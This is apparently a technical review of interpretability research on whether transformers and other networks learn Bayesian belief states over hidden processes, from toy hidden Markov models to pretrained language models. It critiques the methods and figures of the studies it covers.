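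Studies disagree on how much of the readout depends on training. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports that networks with random weights do not show the expected geometry. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports that, for processes with four hidden states, belief states were about as easy to read from an untrained small transformer as from a trained one. A regression on the last four tokens did as well or better. Random weights scramble the recent tokens but don't erase them, so a linear map can still turn the activations into a fair estimate of the belief state. A rough match is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. The Mess3 result is stronger evidence because the fine detail of the fractal appears only with training.

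### Belief states with the same next-token forecast

A weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-token forecast determines the belief state, so a network that stored only accurate forecasts would also hold all the information in the belief state. To separate forecasts from belief states, Shai and colleagues used the Random–Random–XOR process (RRXOR), which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats.

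An observer who knows the first bit of a group gives the next bit even odds, whether the first bit was 0 or 1. But the observer's belief state depends on the first bit, because the next two bits will match if it was 0 and differ if it was 1. RRXOR has five hidden states, but an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began can pass through 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast with others.

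Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched those between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95) but not those between the next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information about the future that the next-token forecast leaves out. Training encourages this even though it scores only next-token predictions, because a distinction that makes no difference to the next token may matter for the one after.

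For this result, Shai and colleagues had to join the residual streams of all layers into one long vector, because no single layer contained the full geometry. This makes sense for the final layer, because it only has to output the next-token forecast, and later positions can get the rest by attending to earlier layers. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a related limit, that a next-token predictor can feed its output layer a vector that is not a belief state.

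The pooled result is still weaker evidence than the one for Mess3, because the regression uses several times as many dimensions and Shai and colleagues describe their shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3. They also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

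### Several hidden processes at once

Real data reflects many changing conditions at once, and a belief state over all their combinations quickly becomes too large to store. Five processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a probability distribution over them has 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so five belief states of two dimensions each, ten in total, contain the same information.

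In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a network learns. They ran three copies of Mess3, with the α and x of the worked example, alongside two copies of Bloch Walk, a process that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. For Bloch Walk, a vector that also varies in two dimensions replaces the belief state. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The network saw only the token's number, with no sign that the token had five parts.

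In a four-layer network with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations after training, down from about 100 at the start. The factored representation would use 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. A 480-dimensional network also stayed close to 10. That result is more important because the 120-dimensional network was too small to hold the joint representation.

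To check whether the belief states occupy separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied the output of each process in turn while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, but the sets together spanned only 12 dimensions. The two numbers would be equal if the sets were exactly orthogonal, so the subspaces are nearly but not completely orthogonal. The separation begins before the first layer, in the embeddings of the 432 tokens. These vary mainly in about 12 dimensions, and different dimensions separate the tokens by the outputs of different processes.

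The network again used about ten dimensions in an experiment where the processes were not independent. They formed a chain, and the rules of each process depended on the outputs of the earlier ones. Each token still reveals every process's output, so an observer can update the five belief states separately.

If a random token sometimes replaces the real one, separate belief states lose information, because a token that would be surprising coming from one process makes it more likely that the whole token is noise, which affects the belief states for the other four. Yet at every noise level, the networks' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps and gained more only later. With 20 percent noise, they stayed near the factored prediction throughout training.

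Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. The separate belief states may also come first just because learning them reduces the loss fastest. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, but more weakly. In a small one, 10 dimensions explained 95 percent of the variance, but one twice as wide needed 16.

These experiments all used artificial tokens, but *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests for belief states about a hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking prose.

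### Whether the network uses the belief states

Like any probe, the linear readout does not show whether the network's forecasts depend on the directions the regression found, or whether the network computes each belief state from the one before. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not directly tested whether the network performs Bayesian updating.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the forecasts on the same Mess3 network. They changed the activations so that the linear readout moved to a chosen belief state, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief state implies. They did this for three planes in activation space. The first came from ordinary linear regression, as in the original study. The second came from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, with the penalty's strength chosen by how well the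 interventions worked. The third came from distributed alignment search, which trains directions on the outcomes of interventions.

| Plane | Error in reading the belief state | Error in the forecast after the change | Angle to the intervention-trained plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

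The plane that reads the belief state best has almost no effect on the network's output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the belief state / (variance of the activations + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty on large weights, so if the activations barely vary in some direction, even a slight correlation with the belief state produces an enormous weight. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5 percent of the squared weight. A change along such a direction can be large enough to move the readout but too small to affect the network's forecast much.

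Testing on held-out sequences doesn't reveal the problem. Ordinary regression still read the belief state about ten times as accurately as ridge regression, but the directions it read from still had no effect on the output. The sharp picture of the fractal therefore depends on directions that the network hardly uses. The two planes that control the forecast show a visibly distorted version, possibly because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities, which are not a linear function of the belief state.

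The ridge result is good evidence that information about the belief state affects the forecast. But Emneby and colleagues intervened at the final normalization, just before the output, where the network must already have its forecast in some form. For Mess3, that forecast determines the belief state. Later positions can't read this part of the network, so the experiment couldn't test whether a changed belief state carries forward. Zhang and Li did test whether a changed state carries forward in recurrent networks on A5, by replacing the networks' memory.

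*Markovian Circuit Tracing* has a similar limit because it also intervenes on the last layer. It replaces an activation with the average for a particular hidden state and compares the output with the token probabilities for that state. When tokens were informative about the state, the average for the right state reduced the mismatch (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. When tokens carried little information about the state, the right and wrong averages worked equally well. In that case, discrete states describe the activations poorly, though the network could still represent a smoothly varying belief state.

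In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models, without fine-tuning. Their results are another reason to test separately whether a probe can read the belief state and whether the model uses it. When the process changed slowly and its tokens were noisy, a linear probe could read the belief state in the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, but even replacing the entire residual stream at the current position in those layers did not steer the forecast. Replacements in later layers did. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe also succeeded, but none of the interventions steered the forecast.

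Dai and colleagues also offer a rival account of what small networks learn. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three hidden states and found that its attention concentrated on the most recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight tokens. Such a network doesn't need to carry a belief state forward, because it can compute each forecast from scratch using a short window.

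The belief-state experiments can't rule out this account. In the worked example, only 55 percent of the knowledge of the state survives each unobserved step, so less than 1 percent remains after eight steps, and a short window gives almost exactly the right belief state. With the longer-lasting states of the 2024 experiment, 27 percent would remain after eight steps, but the sequences were only ten tokens long, so a ten-token window covers the whole sequence. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes attention as adding up a separate contribution from each earlier token, which approximates the belief state without applying the exact update step by step.

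## How attention approximates Bayesian updating

The exact belief-state update is recursive, since each token changes the belief state that the earlier tokens produced. An attention layer instead adds up separate contributions from the tokens so far, and in the first layer each contribution can reflect only one token and its position.

A deep enough network could get around this with an associative scan. The belief state after a sequence is the starting distribution multiplied by one matrix per token and then normalized. A scan can compute this product because matrix multiplication is associative, like the multiplication of permutations. Dai and colleagues point out that the scan needs a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. Their small network reliably predicted a three-state process with a single layer, so it was probably doing something simpler.

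### One correction per token

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a simpler calculation could look like. It starts from the stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run probability of each hidden state and is the best estimate before any token arrives. Each token then contributes a correction, which is the change it would make to the probabilities of the current state if it were the only token the observer had seen:

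approximate belief state = π + sum over all tokens so far of (probabilities of the current state given only that token − π)

They call this constrained belief updating, since it restricts Bayesian updating to the kind of sum that an attention head can compute.

For Mess3 with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, π is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Observing a single 0 changes this to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), so the correction for that token is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). The correction fades with time because the process may change state after emitting the token. The transition matrix has 0.70 on the diagonal and 0.15 everywhere else, so it equals 0.55 times the identity plus a matrix with 0.15 in every entry. The entries of a correction add up to zero, so the second matrix maps it to zero, and each step multiplies the correction by 0.55. In general, the factor is 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix.

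After two 0s, the approximate probability of state 0 is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747. A third 0 raises it to 0.827.

| Tokens so far | Exact probability of state 0 | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| 1, 0 | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| a long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained update adds 0.267 to the probability of state 0 for every new 0. In the exact update, a 0 adds less if the observer already considers state 0 likely. The first 0 adds 0.267, the second 0.255 and the third 0.234. The approximation is worse when tokens are more informative and states last longer. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the values that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, the constrained update would give state 0 a probability of 1.29 after two 0s, above the maximum of 1.

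The February 2025 text of the paper contains two inconsistent formulas for the correction. One is the conditional probability above. The other normalizes each row of the token's matrix separately, which ignores that some starting states make the token more likely than others. After a single 0, it gives 0.522 instead of 0.600. For Mess3, this changes only the size of the corrections, not their direction. The predicted fractal keeps its shape, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with trained networks.

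Most transition matrices have several eigenvalues besides 1. In the spectral form of the constrained update, a different part of the correction is multiplied by each of these eigenvalues at every step, so the parts fade at different rates. Mess3 is an easy case because its other two eigenvalues are both 1 − 3x, so all parts of a correction fade at the same rate.

### Tests in one-layer transformers

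Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3, with a separate model for each pair of α and x, and ran them on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. If the attention head applies the constrained update, its attention weight should be multiplied by 0.55 for each step back in the sequence, whatever the tokens are. The measured weights were close to this prediction.

Attention weights must sum to one, but the factors 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on sum to more than two. The network can compensate by lengthening the vectors that the head copies. It can also adjust the weight on the current token, since that token's embedding is already in the residual stream and can make up any difference.

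The formula also predicts that the vectors the OV-circuit produces for the same token are parallel at every position. In the trained network, these vectors formed three clusters, one per token, at the corners of a triangle. The first token received an unusually large attention weight from the position after it, and its vector was correspondingly shorter, as the formula requires. One prediction failed at the first two positions, where the token embeddings point opposite to the predicted direction. The paper does not explain this.

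Piotrowski and colleagues plotted the attention layer's activations along the directions in which they vary most. This method doesn't use the belief states, so it can't produce their geometry by fitting. The plot showed a fractal that closely matched the one formed by the constrained update and clearly differed from the one formed by the exact belief states. The match was good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and got gradually worse outside that range.

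Even within the range, the formula misses some of the variance after attention. The constrained update varies in only two dimensions, but with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the first two directions account for 89 percent of the variance and a third accounts for another 10 percent. Simplex, the research organisation where two of the paper's authors work, describes the fit at this stage as good but not perfect.

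A single attention head can't reproduce the Bayesian update when x is greater than 1/3. The eigenvalue 1 − 3x is then negative, so the correction from a token changes sign at every step. With x = 0.5, for example, the process is never in the same state twice in a row. If α is 0.6, a 0 one step back lowers the probability of state 0 from 0.333 to 0.2, while a 0 two steps back raises it to 0.4. A head's attention weights are never negative, and the vector it copies from a token is the same for every later position, so it can't reverse the sign of that token's effect.

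Models with one head did predict worse in this range and represented the belief states incompletely. With a second head, the model learned the predicted solution, in which one head handles even distances, the other handles odd distances, and their vectors point in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two plots, because the theory predicted from a property of the data which architecture would fail and how an extra head would fix it.

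The MLP then brings the approximate belief state close to the exact one by stretching some regions of the fractal and compressing others. Piotrowski and colleagues don't give a formula for this transformation. Because the MLP works on each position separately, it can correct the estimate only if sequences that look alike after attention also have similar belief states. In the conference version of the paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper models and report that later layers refine the estimate further.

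A network that builds its belief states this way may never reach the exact ones. Farrugia-Roberts offers a toy model of how this could produce the late rise in readout error. In the model, the activations move steadily towards a target that is close to the exact belief states but doesn't coincide with them. They can pass near the exact states and then move away, so the error falls, rises and levels off. Farrugia-Roberts proposed the model after seeing the error rise, but before it began to level off. The model illustrates the idea but doesn't confirm it, because a simplified version didn't fit the measured curve.

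### Evidence that lies in pairs of tokens

The constrained update fails completely on RRXOR, a process in which every third bit is 1 if the two before it differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states: the start of a three-bit group, "the first bit was 0", "the first bit was 1", "the third bit will be 0" and "the third bit will be 1". In the long run, the start state has probability 1/3 and each of the others has probability 1/6.

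Suppose the observer knows only that the latest token is a 0. That token may be the first bit of its group, so the probability of "the first bit was 0" rises by 1/6 and that of "the first bit was 1" falls by 1/6. The probabilities of the other three states stay the same. One step later, both states lead to "the third bit will be 0" and "the third bit will be 1" with equal probability, so the increase and the decrease cancel. The correction is then exactly zero, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0 in the spectral form.

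Under the formula, only the latest token matters, and the forecast is always even odds. But an observer who has synchronized with the process can predict every third bit with certainty. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on RRXOR represented belief states that carry this information, which it can't have computed with the constrained update.

The formula fails because the evidence lies in whether two bits match, and neither bit alone is informative about that. A transformer can do more than add up corrections to a belief state. For instance, its heads could copy the two bits into different directions of the residual stream, and an MLP could then compare them. This would take several steps, consistent with the finding that the full RRXOR geometry appears only when the residual streams of all layers are pooled. Constrained belief updating is therefore a good account of one-layer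 networks on Mess3, where each token is informative by itself, but not a general account of how transformers form belief states.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that small transformers reproduce exact Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities after taking account of the evidence, to within 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ bits. They test this on "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the experimenter can calculate the right probabilities at every step and there are far too many possible cases for a network to memorize.

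In one task, a random one-to-one mapping pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network is given some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared yet. A second task uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Every sequence comes from a new process, and a ten-token header encodes that process's transition and emission probabilities. The network has to extract the rules from the header and apply them, whereas a network trained on Mess3 can store one fixed set of rules in its weights.

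Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of each network's forecast, which is its uncertainty in bits, with the exact value. Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an average error of 0.003 bits on the mapping task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. MLPs of about the same size, which received the whole context as one long input, were off by 1.85 and 0.41 bits. On a regression task with continuous values, the MLP's forecasts were about six times as far from the exact ones as the transformer's.

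The mapping task is a weak test of Bayesian inference, because a network only needs to keep track of which outputs it has seen. The hidden Markov task is much harder, but with transition matrices drawn at random in this way, an observer typically loses more than half of what it knows about the state at each unobserved step. A network could therefore get very close to the exact belief state from a window of recent tokens, as long as it applied the right probabilities from the header.

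Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the network had learned a recursive update or a calculation that works only up to a fixed length. They trained it to make 20 predictions per sequence, then ran it on longer sequences. The average error was 0.0125 bits over 30 predictions and 0.029 bits over 50. They take the smooth increase as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that doesn't depend on position. But if the first 20 predictions are as accurate as before, the next ten must be off by about 0.037 bits on average, roughly 500 times the error on the first 20. That is still far better than the MLP, but an algorithm that applied the same rule at every position shouldn't lose so much accuracy so soon.

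Some details of the paper are also inconsistent. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden Markov task, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small limits the distance to about 0.007, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The paper also describes the training target both as the next symbol and as the hidden state. This matters because a network trained to output the hidden state would have to compute the belief state, whereas the Mess3 experiments were notable because next-token prediction alone led to one.

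Agarwal and colleagues explain their results with three "inference primitives". Accumulation combines evidence about something that doesn't change, such as the mapping. Transport carries a belief state forward as the hidden state changes. Random-access binding retrieves a stored item by its content. They test this last primitive by listing 16 pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one symbol. They compare transformers with LSTMs and Mamba, a state-space model.

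| Network | Mapping: error in bits | Hidden Markov: error in bits | Retrieval: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

They conclude that transformers have all three primitives, that Mamba has accumulation and transport but does binding poorly, that LSTMs have only accumulation, and that MLPs have none. Since a single task tests each primitive, the classification adds little to the scores. The scores also depend heavily on training. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times the error of the transformer of nearly the same size that Agarwal and colleagues tuned for that task. If tuning can make so much difference, Mamba's lead on this task is weak evidence about how the two architectures compare.

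The claim about LSTMs is the hardest to accept. An LSTM computes its new memory from its old memory and the current input, which is the form a recursive update needs. The LSTMs that Zhang and Li trained on A5 carried a state forward and updated it almost without error. The LSTM more likely failed here because it had to learn the update from a header that changes with every sequence. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows what each architecture achieved under their training, not what it can do in principle.

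Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the transformer that learned the mapping task. In its first layer, the keys for different inputs are closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, which makes it easier for a query to pick out one of them. Attention is spread widely in early layers and becomes more selective in later ones. Removing any layer raises the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer matters far more than the others. Late in training, the attention outputs settle along a curve ordered by the entropy of the exact answer, which they interpret as a representation of uncertainty. But in this task the entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so the curve could just as well represent the position in the sequence.

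*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a clear limit when it tested whether a transformer can infer what kind of rule produced its data. In one experiment, half of the mappings were rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap around at 16, and the other half were random one-to-one mappings. The first input-output pair is equally likely under both. A second pair that fits the same rotation is 15 times as likely under a rotation as under a random mapping, which raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.938. A third raises it to 0.995.

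A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this task to within 0.12 bits when each token always stood for the same number. When the tokens' meanings changed with every sequence and a header gave their order, the error was 1.28 bits, and a model 112 times as large also failed. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whatever the symbols are called. The network could handle changing symbols when the rule depended only on relations between them, such as a mapping that returns each symbol to itself when applied twice. It seems to have learned Bayesian answers for particular kinds of input, not a general procedure for applying Bayes' rule.

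### Estimating an unknown process

In the experiments so far, the network either learned the rules of a process during training or read them in a header. Without either, it must estimate them from the sequence itself. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, using Markov chains with visible states and transition probabilities that differ for every sequence. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, and A has occurred four times in a three-state chain and been followed by B three times, the best estimate of the probability that B follows A again is (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or about 0.57. Two attention layers can get close to this by counting. The first records the previous token at every position, as in an ordinary induction head, and the second spreads its attention evenly over all tokens that followed an earlier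 A. This gives the plain frequency, 3/4 in the example, which approaches the best estimate as the sequence gets longer. During training, the networks first gave all tokens equal probability, then used each token's overall frequency, and then switched quite suddenly to counting transitions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough even if the next token depends on any fixed number of earlier ones. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes Edelman and colleagues for assuming unlimited training data and not testing whether the networks still work on a different distribution of chains. Simplex regards induction heads as one way of working out which of several sources produced a text, which would make them a special case of belief updating.

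Hidden Markov models with unknown rules are harder, because the states the network would need to count are invisible. Dai and colleagues gave sequences from 75 such processes to 12 pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. As the sequences got longer, the models' forecasts generally approached those of an observer who knows the rules. No single known algorithm matched the models on all processes, but the closest included n-gram predictors and spectral methods. N-gram predictors learn from the sequence how to forecast the next token from the last n tokens. Spectral methods estimate the rules from the frequencies of short token combinations and then update a belief state recursively.

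Dai and colleagues then patched the quantities that these algorithms compute into the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. For a process that changed slowly and had noisy tokens, patching an n-gram forecast based on the last four tokens steered the model's output more effectively than patching the spectral belief state. Patching a forecast based only on the latest token had almost no effect. The model's forecasts also matched those of an n-gram predictor within 64 tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the forecast from a limited window rather than performing the optimal recursive inference.

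This case is more demanding than the small networks. An exact observer keeps about two thirds of its knowledge of the state after four unobserved steps of this process, so it would benefit from looking back much further than four tokens. The patching experiments favour the n-gram account over the spectral one, but they don't rule out that the model tracks something close to the exact belief state. The n-gram quantity has an advantage over the spectral belief state in steering a next-token forecast because it is already a set of scores for the next token, and patching the exact belief state into the later layers also steered the output.

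## Belief states in models of natural text

A model that predicts English well probably tracks hidden conditions such as the topic, the speaker or the mood. But nobody can write down the states and transition probabilities of the process behind English, so researchers can't compute an exact belief state to compare with the model's activations. They have worked around this by including a hidden variable in generated text, by prompting pretrained models with data from a simple known source, and by using the model's own judgements as the standard.

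Three claims about belief states need separate tests. Probes test whether a belief state can be read from the activations. Testing whether the model updates that state by Bayes' rule requires comparing it with an exact Bayesian observer as evidence comes in. Interventions test whether the model's predictions depend on the state.

### A hidden variable planted in generated text

Jerpelea added a hidden variable to text generated by the teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The variable uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the teacher's residual stream. Jerpelea chose eight nearly perpendicular directions whose features don't occur together in ordinary text, and added one of them to the residual stream at every token, which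 slightly changes which words the teacher produces.

The hidden state is the steering direction in use, one of eight arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changes to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasts about 20 tokens on average. The idea comes from *Subliminal Steering*, in which Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a steered teacher's output partly acquires the steering direction, even when the output seems unrelated to it.

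An observer with access to the teacher can compute the exact belief state about this variable, however complex the rest of the text is:

new probability of state j ∝ (probability that the process is now in j) × (probability of the token if the teacher is steered along j)

Suppose the observer is certain that the last state was 3. Before the next token, state 3 has probability 0.95 and states 2 and 4 have 0.025 each. If the token is twice as likely under state 4 as under the other two, the probabilities become 0.927 for state 3, 0.024 for state 2 and 0.049 for state 4. A single token usually changes the probabilities only slightly, so the observer has to combine evidence from many tokens. The calculation is exact only if earlier steering affects later tokens solely through the words themselves. Jerpelea ensured this by having the teacher reprocess the text, without steering, before each new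 token.

Jerpelea trained the student, a transformer with 110 million parameters, from scratch on only the text of 400,000 of these documents, each 256 tokens long. Jerpelea also trained two control students, one of them on unsteered text. The other learned from text with the same eight directions and the same average duration, but each change could lead to any of the other seven states. Jerpelea then used ridge regression to predict the exact belief state from each student's activations on new documents from the ring process.

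| Student's training text | R² at the best layer | Accuracy in naming the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Jumps to any state | 0.41 | 52% |
| Unsteered | low | above chance (12.5%) |
| Exact observer, for comparison | – | 76.2% |

This is good evidence that a probe can read the belief state, at least roughly, from a model trained on natural-looking text. But most of the ring student's score doesn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea attributes the remaining gap of 0.08 to the student having learned which states can follow each other. The two steered students scored the same on the part of each document before the first change, which supports this explanation. If the ring student were just better at recognizing steered text, it should have scored higher there too.

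The gap is still a weak basis for a claim about Bayesian updating. It comes from one student per corpus, so it's unclear how much two students trained on the same text would differ. Combining evidence across tokens would also have helped the control student, since the states in its training text lasted just as long. The gap therefore measures only what the ring adds. An observer given everything except the ring would show how large this difference should be, but Jerpelea doesn't report one. Neither score distinguishes recursive updating from adding up evidence over a window of recent tokens.

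Jerpelea also averaged the student's activations over the tokens in each state to see how it represents the states themselves. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. This could be because activations just after a change may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only tokens before the first change. The ring disappeared from the two directions of greatest variance, but a circle in another plane still explained 38 percent of the variance among the averages at layer 11. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, while for both control students it ranked near the middle.

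The ranking is strong evidence that the order comes from the training text, but the effect is modest. Averaged over all orderings, such a fit explains 2/7 of the variance (about 29 percent), because it uses two of the seven dimensions in which eight points can vary.

Jerpelea interprets the ring as the geometry of the concepts, distinct from the belief state, but the two may be hard to separate. Even before the first change, an observer doesn't know that the state hasn't changed, so its belief state gives more probability to the current state's neighbours than to distant states. If the activations encode this belief state, averaging them would produce a ring, which would be further evidence that the student has learned the transitions. Jerpelea ran no interventions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student's predictions depend on either structure.

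### Numbers from a known distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model trained on ordinary text. They prompted it with lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its next-token probabilities directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities closely matched the distribution.

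The activations moved along one smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and along another as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200. A linear classifier could distinguish nine means, spaced 50 apart, with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. A single number drawn with a standard deviation of 100 provides far too little information to identify the mean this accurately, so the first layer must already combine many numbers, which an attention head could do by averaging them.

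These probes read only an estimate of the mean. A belief state would also include the remaining uncertainty about the mean, which is about 100/√n after n numbers, or 10 after 100 numbers. At that point, the uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the next number only from 100 to about 100.5, so a model that tracked only the estimate would give almost the same output.

The hidden Markov prompts that Dai and colleagues gave Qwen-3-1.7B are a better test because the exact belief state is a full set of probabilities. A linear probe on the 243 leading principal components of the activations recovered this belief state almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. At layer 20, the readout showed a noisy version of the fractals found in small networks trained on such data. Restricting the probe to leading components also helps avoid the directions of negligible variance that misled ordinary regression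 in the Mess3 network. These results are the clearest evidence that a belief state can be read from a model trained on text, although the input here was not text.

### Whether the updates follow Bayes' rule

Sarfati and colleagues tested how the model updates by giving it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its forecast quickly moved to the new value. The forecast's spread first widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

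The paper compares this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution. Three hundred numbers after the switch, this observer would still expect a mean of about 392, with a standard deviation of 196. Llama adapted much faster, so it doesn't follow Bayes' rule under that assumption. It might follow Bayes' rule under a different one, since an observer who considers sudden changes possible would also abandon the old mean quickly. When the numbers switched back and forth repeatedly, the model adapted faster each time, as if it had learned to expect changes. But it took longer to settle on the new spread than the few dozen numbers such an observer should need.

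*Density Estimation with LLMs* (2024) gives a rival account, describing the same kind of forecast as kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every number seen so far and adds the bumps up, without estimating a mean or variance. The paper reports that a version with only two adjustable parameters, the bump's shape and width, closely reproduces how the models' forecasts develop.

Coin flips make the comparison with Bayes' rule simpler. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after 75 heads in 100 flips is 76/102, or about 0.745. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models start from poor priors and tend to ignore the coin's stated bias, but then update much as Bayes' rule requires. *BayesBench* (2026) found that over 100 flips, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too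 close to even odds and larger ones often went too close to 0 or 1. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain that overconfidence, because most priors have little effect after so many flips.

An earlier test does not depend on the prior. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that language models violate it and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. Together, these results support the weaker claim that pretrained models move in the direction of the evidence but often by the wrong amount.

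### Whether predictions depend on the readout

Sarfati and colleagues also tried changing the forecast by altering the last layer's activations. They took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the average activation for lists with a mean of 700. When the forecast's mean reached 500, its spread was far too wide. Moving the activations along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. Moving them using the probes also worked, but only for means between 300 and about 500, and only if the direction changed along the way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise reports more natural outputs when interventions follow the curve of the activations.

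These interventions show that the forecast depends on the activations' position along the curve. However, Sarfati and colleagues intervened close to the output, as Emneby and colleagues did in the Mess3 network, so they didn't test how the model computes the forecast or whether an altered estimate carries forward to later numbers.

Another intervention found a quantity that can be read from the model but that the model apparently doesn't need. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prompted pretrained models with up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain a Bayesian observer would be after each set. In four of five models, the main direction of variation in the last layer correlated with this uncertainty at about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, the correlation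 was 0.03.

Removing the corresponding direction from the values at five layers of Pythia-410M reduced the correlation between that direction and the model's uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed the accuracy of the model's uncertainty by less than 1 percent. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the direction may just be a by-product of the calculation.

One of the paper's controls also casts doubt on what the direction measures. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples and expected the Bayesian observer to learn nothing from the shuffled examples. But in their formula, the observer's uncertainty depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling doesn't change. The models responded differently to shuffled labels because they are sensitive to whether a label suits its word, which the formula ignores.

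### Stories and web text

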